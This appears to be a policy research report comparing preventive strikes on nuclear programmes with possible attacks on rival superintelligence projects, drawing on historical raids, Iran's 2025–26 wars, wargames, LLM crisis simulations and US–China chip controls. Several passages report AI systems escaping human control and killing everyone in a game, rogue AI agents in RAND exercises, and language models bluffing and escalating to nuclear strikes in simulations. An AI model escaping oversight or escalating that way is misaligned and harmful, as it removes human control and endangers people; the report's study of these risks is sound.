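Israel's raid on Osirak destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was already at war with Iran, which left it badly placed to fight Israel too. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. But a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the attack triggered a far more focused and determined Iraqi effort to get nuclear weapons. By 1991, when the Gulf War interrupted that effort, Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon.

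Nobody can know what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the Osirak reactor. If Iraq intended to use the reactor to make a bomb, the raid removed a quick route to one, but it also gave Saddam Hussein a stronger reason to find a slower route. An attack on an AI laboratory could have the same mixed effect, because the government might respond by taking over a commercial project and moving it somewhere secret.

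Syria also had a single reactor, and after Israel bombed it, Syria bulldozed the ruins. President George W. Bush had refused an Israeli request for the United States to bomb the site. He thought that the air force could easily destroy it but that an attack without warning or public justification would cause "severe blowback". But few leaders condemned Israel for the attack. Syria benefited from staying silent, since a government that does not admit to having a secret reactor is under less pressure to retaliate when it is destroyed.

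Stuxnet did not lead to open war either. Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges at its Natanz plant and went on enriching uranium. American prosecutors later charged Iranians over cyberattacks on American banks, which many observers saw as retaliation. The case suggests that states can limit escalation after a cyberattack, but also that an attack mild enough to allow this may not stop the programme.

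### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones, and had the experts to rebuild.

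Their first argument no longer held by 2025, because Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes the year before. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian military and nuclear sites, and the United States joined the attack, using 14 of its largest earth-penetrating bombs. President Trump declared the programme "obliterated". The Union of Concerned Scientists cites reports of a classified American assessment that the bombing might have delayed an Iranian bomb by only a few months.

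By October 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. The delay at those sites has therefore lasted longer than the early estimate suggested. But the agency could not verify what had happened to 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. In November it reported that it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that inspectors had been unable to visit Iran's enrichment sites since the June strikes.

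The attackers destroyed buildings but lost much of their knowledge of the programme, so they can't be sure that they succeeded. Any rumour of a hidden plant could become a reason to attack again.

The second attack, on February 28, 2026, led to a much larger war, which killed thousands of people. American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader and struck targets across the country. Iran fired on American allies around the Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global fuel crisis. In May, Iranian drones hit a working nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, according to the United Nations' *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*.

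The nuclear programme was only one of the stated reasons for this war. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said that the United States had to act before Israel attacked and Iran retaliated against Americans. If that was a real motive, Israel helped determine when the United States went to war. A state trying to block all ASI projects could face the same pressure from a more frightened ally.

More than nine months later, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and on December 4 Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported. Blocking a programme by force has become a continuing task, as one would expect from Powell's argument about the cost of deterring a rival year after year.

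Israel is almost certainly the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, so its attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran also look like the defence of a regional monopoly. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. *Unfair Fights*, a study of preventive conflict over emerging nuclear programmes, concludes that such conflict is more likely when one side starts out much stronger, and that a rising state's approach to equality is not especially dangerous. The United States held back from attacking the Soviet Union, while Israel attacked states it could expect to beat. An actor trying to block all rivals from superintelligence might follow the same pattern, using force against weaker countries and bargaining with strong ones.

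### When the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons

None of the five operations in the table hit a nuclear-armed state, so they are poor evidence of what would happen if China attacked an American data centre, or the United States a Chinese one. The relevant cases are the calls for American strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet threat to China in 1969 and a few plans against Israel. Libya wanted to hit Dimona after the Osirak raid but found no partner. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991, during the Gulf War, but they landed nowhere near it, and Israel did not retaliate.

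No state has carried out a peacetime attack on the nuclear programme of a country that already had the bomb. This is encouraging, but there have been few serious opportunities. If a government that went as far in considering an attack as the Soviet Union did in 1969 had an even chance of carrying it out, two such crises would still both end without an attack a quarter of the time.

The early Soviet and Chinese arsenals were also small, and their owners could not have been sure of hitting back. Today the United States, Russia and China can all expect some of their nuclear weapons to survive an attack. That should make an attack on their ASI projects less likely than one on China was in 1969. But China already had nuclear weapons in 1969, so a Soviet attack could at best have reduced the danger, whereas a government that attacked an unfinished ASI project might hope to prevent the danger altogether.

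### Reactors and data centres

A large data centre is easier to find than a centrifuge hall, but harder to assess. Inspectors can calculate roughly how many bombs a stock of enriched uranium could make, but no one can make a similar calculation from a building full of chips. The CIA's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb was wrong by four years. The gap between the leading AI projects may be only a few months, so a much smaller error could mislead a state about which project is ahead.

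Governments usually had years to decide whether to attack a rival's weapons programme. India considered attacking Kahuta between 1982 and 1987, and American officials debated China's programme for more than a year. Both governments ended up accepting the programmes. An intelligence explosion might leave only weeks. The project could then be finished before its rivals decided whether to attack, or they could attack before anyone found a reason to wait. Draper, citing earlier work by Bostrom, reports that the lag between leader and follower in six technology races of the twentieth century ranged from about one month to 60 months. A three-month delay could decide a close AI race, though it hardly mattered to Iraq's nuclear programme.

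Private ownership may not protect AI projects much. The Osirak and Bushehr reactors were officially civilian and had French and West German suppliers, respectively, but attackers bombed both. An addition to the Geneva Conventions specifically restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, and there is no comparable rule specifically for data centres. But a commercial data centre may serve customers all over the world, including companies in the attacker's country, so bombing one could anger more governments than the raid on Osirak did.

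The biggest difference between AI and nuclear programmes may be that AI is much easier to copy. Iraq had no backup of the Osirak reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981. *Seeking the Bomb*, by the political scientist Vipin Narang, argues that fear of preventive action leads states to hide their nuclear programmes or find a powerful protector. An AI developer could do both more easily, by moving its model to a secret site or to an ally's data centres.

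Chips are much harder to copy than models, and only a few companies can make the best ones. France's refusal to supply Iraq after 1981 may therefore be a better guide than the raid. A state that wanted to slow a rival's AI without starting a war could cut off the rival's chip supply, but the rival might then try to seize or destroy the factories it could no longer buy from.

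## Wargames, simulations and numerical forecasts

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's ASI project, but wargames can simulate that decision. Players take the roles of presidents, officials or company heads and choose their moves, and a moderator or a set of rules determines the consequences. Researchers have also given these roles to language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Other writers have analysed how a race might end, and a few have given numerical estimates for the outcomes.

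### What a game can reveal

Players have a reason to look for moves the designers never considered, so a game can turn up possibilities a formal model leaves out. Researchers can also hear players explain their choices while short of time and information. In *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, the American think tank CSIS recommends games for studying trade-offs and unlikely events with serious consequences, but accepts that they cannot predict the future.

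The share of games that end in war is not the probability of war. Designers often start a game in the middle of a crisis, so the share applies at best to crises of that kind. If players recommended an attack in half of all sessions and such a crisis had a 10% chance of happening, the chance of an attack would be 5%, assuming real leaders behaved exactly like the players. Real leaders might well be more cautious. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* points out that games push people towards action in a way that reality does not.

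Most games are also run only a few times. If six sessions all ended peacefully, the true rate of war in that game could still be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence). A thousand sessions would give a much more precise estimate of how often the game ends in war, but not of how likely war is in the real world.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to AGI. It usually has four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. The game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, list the roles as the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet. The teams play in rounds, negotiate, and divide limited resources between making AI more powerful and making it safer. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a full game takes four to five hours, and its creators find that people learn more in person than online.

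TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game set in 2026 and played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

The American players chose the export ban themselves, which is some evidence of how people with their backgrounds might think. The moderator supplied the link between the ban and an invasion, so the session is no evidence that a real ban would lead to one. The American team had also begun trying to block rivals, without violence, while it continued to race.

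After the invasion, the teams kept racing because none trusted the others, and they put their resources into more powerful AI instead of safety research. In the game, one team released a model in 2027 without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and killed everyone.

This ending is weak evidence too. The designers believe that extremely powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will very probably be dangerous, and they built that belief into the rules. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, is one of the game's creators and had already told the players that a catastrophe was only a matter of time if they kept neglecting safety. He hoped they would leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things could go wrong.

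A single session depends heavily on who plays. In one five-player game, one person made all of China's moves. That person had played before and opened with secret moves backed by large resources. Another player might have opened by offering talks.

Patterns across many games are more informative than the outcome of a single game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games over four years and relies on the judgement of the game's senior facilitators, who concluded that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Cyberwarfare was common in the games, which fits the view that states would start with milder forms of conflict. But all 43 games shared the designers' assumptions, so they are not 43 independent tests of those assumptions.

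Intelligence Rising starts as a race, and teams decide during play whether to block their rivals. To compare racing with blocking, researchers would have to run the game many times from two starting positions, one with the teams level and one with a single team far ahead.

### RAND's games and crisis exercises

*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes Breakwater, a game RAND designed to study preventive attack directly. RAND wants to learn when the United States or China might use cyberattacks, military force or other hostile means to slow the other's AI progress. It also wants to learn how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks players take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

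Either country in this rivalry could try to block the other, and RAND considers both motives that Burdette and Demelash compared: securing a lead and keeping the rival from reaching AGI first. The April 2026 paper offers first observations and hypotheses from early plays of the game. These can suggest what to test next but are too preliminary to show how often either motive would lead to an attack. Like most of the formal models, the game covers only two countries.

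An earlier RAND game, Tsunami, has a wider subject. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes it as a way to explore how national leaders make decisions while bringing AGI into their societies and facing economic, military and cultural problems at the same time.

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes another RAND exercise, "Cyber Surprise", which gives the clearest example of players who wanted to block a rival. In six sessions in 2025, RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president in a crisis.

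At the start, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that can find and repair software weaknesses. As China repairs its networks, American spies begin to lose access they have had for years. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing, but the attacker could also be an AI that has escaped its operators, or someone else taking advantage of the confusion.

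Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or to use the remaining access before it disappeared. Some suggested stealing the model. Several called the choice "use-it-or-lose-it" and were willing to risk retaliation because they feared a lasting shift in power. Yet they had little reliable information about what the Chinese system could do or how advanced comparable American models were.

Waiting for better evidence is risky when sabotage will soon be less likely to work. Suppose sabotage has a 60% chance of working today and a 10% chance next week, and officials are 60% sure that Beijing is behind the attacks. If they act today, they have a 36% chance of sabotaging the guilty party. If they wait a week and learn for certain who is responsible, the chance is at most 10%. They are therefore tempted to act at once, despite a 40% chance of retaliating against a government that had not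 attacked them.

These sessions show that experienced people can quickly come to favour sabotage when they think a rival is gaining a permanent advantage. The result fits what Predd and colleagues found about players who believed in a first-mover advantage. But everyone in Cyber Surprise played an American official, so no Chinese team could retaliate or offer a deal. The players were also giving advice, and a president who had to give the order might have chosen differently.

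Some of the violence in such exercises is scripted. In the scenario behind RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China stirs up American anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. RAND ran this scenario seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. Because the designers wrote the attacks into the scenario, they are not evidence of whether China would carry them out. The players' difficulties are better evidence, since a real government might also struggle to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart quickly enough to respond to an attack on a data centre.

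In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency*, the attackers are rogue AI agents, and the players again have trouble working out who is responsible. Of these exercises, this one comes closest to depicting a super-individual, but the agents are not trying to stop every other AI project.

According to RAND's Rich Girven, his team ran 52 two-hour exercise sessions in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play, which works out to roughly 13 people per session. The sessions covered nine scenarios, so each scenario had fewer than six runs on average. That is enough to notice how people reason but not to measure how often they would choose an attack.

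Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a series of White House meetings to prepare for AGI, in which officials played out possible American and Chinese actions against each other. The details are classified.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have begun to run simulated crises in which AI systems make all the decisions, because human players are expensive and get tired, while a language model can play hundreds of games in a few hours. The results mainly suggest what might happen if governments relied on automated advice in a crisis, and are not evidence of how human leaders would choose.

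*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with eight imaginary countries, all run by copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every country could choose from 27 types of action, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack and others with no conflict. The researchers ran the experiment with each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and did not tell the models that they were in a simulation.

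All five models escalated in some form, sometimes suddenly, and most did so even in games that began peacefully. They tended to build up their forces in response to each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some gave deterrence or striking first as the reason for an attack. Rivera and colleagues warn that their instructions to the models probably influenced these choices. Each game also used eight copies of one model, which share the same tendencies, whereas the governments in a real race would differ.

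Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. One power had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who liked risk. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

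On each turn a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended move and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described to the models only in words, without numbers to show which was more extreme. Occasionally the simulation replaced a move with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised attack, and only the side whose move was replaced was told it was unintended.

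The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none withdrew or gave in to its opponent's demands. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. Conflict escalated faster when both sides had a record of doing what they announced. War on the Rocks reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare.

If governments took advice from systems like these, a threat of sabotage under MAIM could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Accidents like those in the games could also happen in a race to ASI. A government's hacker might do far more damage than ordered, and the victim would see only the damage.

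Deadlines greatly affected the results. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. It was often passive in open-ended crises, but became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it was about to lose at a deadline. A government that expects its rival to complete ASI within weeks also faces a deadline, and officials who had tested an AI adviser only in open-ended crises might not know how it would behave.

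It is less clear why the models escalated. A War on the Rocks article reports a separate game in which two nuclear-armed countries had a long border dispute and the models could propose any move. The models found ways to avoid war, even after one side got new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when that side was instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms. These runs suggest that escalation could come from the goals people set, although some analysts blame training data that contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about compromise.

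Each version was run only a few times, and the game differed from Payne's both in its goals and in letting models invent their own moves, so the results do not show which difference mattered. If the goals explain the results, an AI adviser's instructions could themselves be dangerous. An actor trying to block all rivals would tell its adviser to prevent any of them from getting ASI, a goal that leaves little room for compromise.

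Running more games would not necessarily help. If a model is biased towards attack, a thousand games would measure that bias precisely without showing what an unbiased adviser would recommend. Researchers also need to compare models with people. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues on a crisis between the United States and China, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

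Newer or larger models might also behave differently. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) notes that Payne did not use the companies' top-tier versions, which a defence ministry would presumably want. It also notes that the scenarios were extreme, with regimes often facing a first strike or annihilation.

### Scenarios worked out on paper

A written scenario has no players, so its author must decide what every actor does. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) presents eight scenarios for a world with AGI. In one, "Cold War 2", AGI development is decentralised and strengthens America's rivals, especially China.

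The full report compares centralised with decentralised development, which resembles the contrast between one actor blocking all rivals and a race. But RAND judges each outcome by whether it would be good or bad for the United States, and either kind could come about with or without a war. For example, the United States could keep its lead by winning a war.

A campaigner for an international agreement to stop anyone from building ASI describes another set of scenarios, with three dangers that humanity must all avoid. Nuclear powers might fight before anyone finishes an ASI. An ASI that nobody can control might kill everyone. If neither happens, whoever controls the ASI might rule the world permanently. War is mainly a danger when states race, while permanent rule is mainly a danger when one actor succeeds in blocking its rivals.

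The argument for war rests on three assumptions:

- ASI would let its owner take over every other country at little cost or risk.
- Governments will understand this before the race is over.
- They will consider losing the race as bad as the destruction of their major cities.

If all three assumptions are true, a state that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack. If the leader has protected its data centres too well for sabotage to work, the losing state may try to cripple the leader's whole country. Under the first assumption, the winner also has a reason to block everyone else, because a second ASI could overthrow it.

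The result depends heavily on the third assumption, about how bad losing the race is compared with nuclear war. Suppose that an attack would certainly stop the rival but carried a 50% risk of nuclear war, and that without the attack the state would certainly lose. On a scale where nuclear war is 100, the attack has an expected harm of 50. It halves the expected harm if losing is as bad as nuclear war, but raises it from 30 to 50 if losing is only 30% as bad.

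The campaigner also sees no strong mechanism to stop such a conflict from escalating to nuclear war. This is a judgement about governments, not a consequence of the three assumptions, and Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI is a reason to doubt it. One critic replied that the scenario leaves out the friction, uncertainty and risk aversion normal in policymaking. Another thought that a large lead in AI would not be enough for an easy takeover of China. In this critic's view, the leader would probably need to be at least a year ahead, cripple its rivals without being noticed, and build a great many drones and robots.

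The campaigner's own solution is an international agreement. A reader objected that the same competitive pressure would lead somebody to start a secret project. The campaigner answered that governments which understood the danger would treat such a project as a declaration of war. That might deter cheating, but a false accusation could then start a war, so the agreement would be safe only if inspectors rarely made mistakes.

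### What the published numbers measure

One online forecast gives a 17% chance of a unipolar outcome, in which one country gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. It gives a 25% chance of a multipolar outcome, in which no country has such an advantage at any time up to the end of the century. The remaining 58% is for existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses power, most likely because AI takes over. The forecaster thinks there is about an even chance that the world will have settled into one of the three by the end of 2031.

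The figures come from the forecaster's four guesses about how likely the leading project is to aim for each kind of world and how likely each attempt is to avoid catastrophe.

| What the leading project aims for | Chance that it does so | Chance that the attempt avoids catastrophe | Success | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unipolar world | 2/3 | 1/4 | 17% | 50% |
| A multipolar world | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% | 8% |

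The probabilities of the two successes and the two catastrophes add up to 100%. Six sevenths of the chance of catastrophe comes from attempts at a unipolar world, because the forecaster expects those attempts to be more common and more dangerous. If half of all unipolar attempts avoided catastrophe instead of a quarter, the overall chance of catastrophe would fall from 58% to 42%.

These numbers are forecasts of the final outcome, not probabilities of war. The forecaster accepts that a global nuclear war could set civilisation back by decades or centuries, but expects the survivors eventually to face the same choice again. Such a war could therefore come before any of the three outcomes without being counted in the forecast. An AI takeover could also kill everyone without any fighting between states.

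Calculating a probability of war from the forecast requires knowing how likely war is on each path. If the chance is 30% when the leader aims for a unipolar world and 10% when it aims for a multipolar one, the overall chance of war is about 23%. If the two figures are swapped, it is about 17%. The forecast is compatible with both cases, although the more dangerous path differs between them.

The categories also don't match this report's two scenarios, a race and a single actor blocking all rivals. The multipolar outcome includes an ASI project shared by all the nuclear powers, a long period of MAIM, and a country that wins the race and then gives up its power. Of these, only the long period of MAIM resembles a race. A unipolar attempt might begin as an ordinary race and involve no blocking until the end.

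Two of the stories behind the forecast show how much can depend on one decision. In both, other countries discover a secret ASI project before it is finished. In the first, the leader offers small concessions, the others underestimate the danger, and the leader uses the extra months to gain a decisive advantage. In the second, the others make serious threats and the leader agrees to a joint project. Neither story ends in war, but the forecaster thinks a country caught in this position would probably face escalating threats, sabotage or attack.

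There appears to be no survey or public forecasting question that covers the likelihood of war both with several superintelligence projects and with only one. Without both estimates, readers cannot use published forecasts to judge which situation carries the greater risk of war.

A badly worded question could also mislead, because war can reduce the number of projects. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 possible futures, and war breaks out in 10 of them. In six of those 10, the war destroys every ASI project but one. Of the 90 peaceful futures, 14 have a single project for other reasons. War has occurred in six of the 20 futures with one project, or 30%, and in four of the 80 with several, or 5%. A single project looks six times as dangerous, even though the war came first in all six cases. A better question would be how likely war is in the years after a given date, given the number of projects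 on that date. It would also have to specify whether a single leader was trying to block everyone else or merely happened to be alone.

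## What governments and their advisers have said and done

The United States and China are behaving more like two racers than like a blocker and its target. American officials say they are in a race and intend to win it, but it is less clear how far China has joined. The United States also uses trade rules to slow China down, which is a mild form of blocking, but neither government has openly threatened to attack the other's AI projects.

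### "Whoever wins SI wins"

President Trump said this to reporters on November 20, 2026 (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for all artificial intelligence. American statements about superintelligence are therefore often about chips and chatbots that already exist. Readers who take them to be about ASI will overestimate how far Washington has accepted the case for a decisive race.

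Trump's remark could mean that the winner will dominate every other country, or only that it will have the richest companies. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a narrower reason for staying ahead. He called Chinese models dangerous because attackers use them to break into computer systems, and argued that the best defence was to keep American laboratories at the frontier.

In September Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he put the American lead at a year or more, perhaps a year and a half. Public comparisons suggest a lead of two to seven months, although secret models might account for some of the difference. Overestimating the lead may help keep the peace for a while, as it may have done before the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. But a president who believes the lead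 is 18 months could react badly to learning that it is three.

Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's official documents contain little about AGI. An essay on the website Personal Learnings points out that the 2017 national AI plan mentioned it only once, in passing. The recent "AI+" initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, does not refer to it directly. Xi Jinping did not mention it either when he spoke about AI's strategic importance at a special Politburo session.

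The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, thinks it is a mistake to conclude from this that the Communist Party doesn't care about AGI. The Chinese state builds computing centres and pays for research, and it expects companies such as Alibaba to turn breakthroughs into products. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and ASI the ultimate goal. His words are good evidence of Alibaba's aims but weaker evidence of Xi's. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success as a sign of American state power, and Americans who quote Wu may be making the same inference from a Chinese company to the Chinese state.

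China may also be taking a different route. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents official support for AI in robots and drones, partly as a path to AGI. An American agency that counted only chips and language models could miss this kind of progress. Kyle Chan told Congress in written testimony that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered.

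In July 2026 Xi gave a speech that presented China as the leader of a new global AI order. CSIS's *Red Kraken* treats the speech as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. But a government could lead such an order without being first to ASI, by setting technical standards and supplying other countries with cheap models.

Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, weighs the competing interpretations in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He concludes that China's approach is a messy mixture that is still developing. AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities, but it is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley and might never become one. This view seems the most believable because it explains both why the official plans don't mention AGI and why the companies have such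 ambitions for it.

If Stokes is right, China currently has less reason to attack an American project than it would if it were committed to racing, and the United States has less reason to hurry. That could change quickly, because Chinese leaders hear the American president say that the winner of this contest wins everything, and they may come to believe it.

### Slowing China down

The United States tries to hold China back mainly by restricting its supply of AI chips. For several years Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of these chips.

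In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals the full power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Some American data centres have hundreds of thousands of AI chips, so the limit is less than 1% of what Chinese companies' largest competitors use at a single site.

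The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how the rule also counts "linked" data centres that share work. A company that rented just under the limit from several data centres to train one large model would probably link them, and so still fall under the rule. The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign owner installed years ago, if that owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers.

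To enforce its controls on advanced chips, the United States has to monitor data centres in countries that are not its rivals. Suppliers now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. The Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. A state that tried to block every ASI project would have to do the same monitoring on a much larger scale, and more would be at stake each time it missed something.

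The United States is still far from trying to block all rivals. The new limit on computing power applies to companies from China and about 20 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, but not to British or French ones. Even China can buy the H200, Nvidia's second-best type of chip, with a licence. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

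The effect of the controls is hard to judge. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories lag because they have limited computing power, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes and training on the outputs of American models to copy those models' abilities. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in tighter rules. The publicly visible gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed since 2025 despite the controls, though it might have closed without them.

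China can also apply pressure through rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It dominates their processing, and in 2025 it restricted their export during the trade war. That October it agreed to suspend its latest restrictions for a year, while the United States agreed to stop expanding its list of controlled exports, as The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reported. The two governments have since extended their trade truce by two months, into January 2027. Each can hurt the other's industry without using force, which gives both something to bargain with.

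If export controls work, the United States has less reason to attack a Chinese project, because that project is less likely to succeed. But China then has more reason to go to war, because it is less likely to catch up and so has more to fear from the American project.

### Why Taiwan matters

China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Companies make and package most AI chips on the island. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving this work to the United States would take years, and that the country may not have that long. A war over Taiwan could therefore cut off the supply of chips to American AI projects, even if it began for reasons unrelated to AI.

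Competition over AI could also make a war over Taiwan more likely. The more successfully the United States keeps the best chips from China, the less China loses if Taiwan's chip factories stop working. A Chinese government that feared an American lead might then see a blockade as a way to slow the United States without bombing its territory. A blockade becomes less effective for this purpose as new factories open elsewhere, so China might also feel that it had to act soon. The competition also gives the United States another reason to defend Taiwan.

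This argument has limits. Chinese industry also depends on less advanced Taiwanese chips, and China would lose far more than chips in a war. A blockade might also achieve little. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an online essay with a quantitative model, estimates that even extensive attacks on computing hardware would delay either country's progress towards superintelligence by roughly one to five years. A government could shorten the delay by taking over the chips that survived. A five-year delay might decide a close race, but it would be a small gain from a war between nuclear powers if the other side could then start again.

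### The Stokes report

Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, drew attention mainly for what it suggests the United States might do if China were about to win. It considers four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. A state that was behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through cyberattack or physical infiltration. Stokes thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). The last option is to destroy data centres with missiles and bombs, which Stokes describes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to cause escalation.

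Stokes's nine recommendations are milder, and none is to bomb anything. One is to run an exercise in which officials work out when and how they might step in to keep China from building AGI. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Stokes also wants diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems.

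Press accounts blurred these distinctions. The headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents an option as an instruction, and the article reports Stokes as saying that the United States "should" attempt sabotage. Wilkins quotes the same passage as saying that a lagging state "could" do so. Both articles also present Stokes as assuming that AGI is inevitable, but the CNAS report explores what might follow if AGI arrives, without judging whether it will. Stokes also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. Neither article mentions this argument, which weakens the case for a strike.

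Stokes, a former official, did include an attack on China, a nuclear-armed country, in a list of options that the government should study, and critics had good reason to object. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, said that it would be "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centres because of how China might use them in future. TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. The second question is awkward for Stokes because China is behind for now, so the same reasoning would support a Chinese attack on the United States.

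China's reply came in the state newspaper Global Times. The editorial *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warns that the global digital order would collapse if any country's computers or power grids could count as a strategic threat. It also notes that Kurt Campbell, one of the think tank's founders, later became a senior White House official, and suggests that Stokes's ideas could enter official policy in the same way.

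A think tank's options are not government policy. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) carries a standing notice that the organisation takes no institutional positions and that its publications express only their authors' views. Frelinger and Mueller at RAND recommended something quite different four months before Stokes's report came out, urging the United States to avoid an all-out race and make itself harder to disrupt. Even an official plan would not prove that the government intended to attack, since several governments planned strikes on nuclear programmes and then decided against them.

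Officials might learn from a private exercise how poor their information would be and how badly a strike could end. But when the discussion is public, Chinese leaders learn that Americans are thinking about bombing them. Those leaders may not trust the disclaimer that the discussion doesn't represent the institution's position any more than Americans would trust a similar disclaimer in a Chinese military journal.

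### Iran's attacks on Amazon

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports damage to the buildings and interruptions to their power. The fire suppression systems also caused water damage. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

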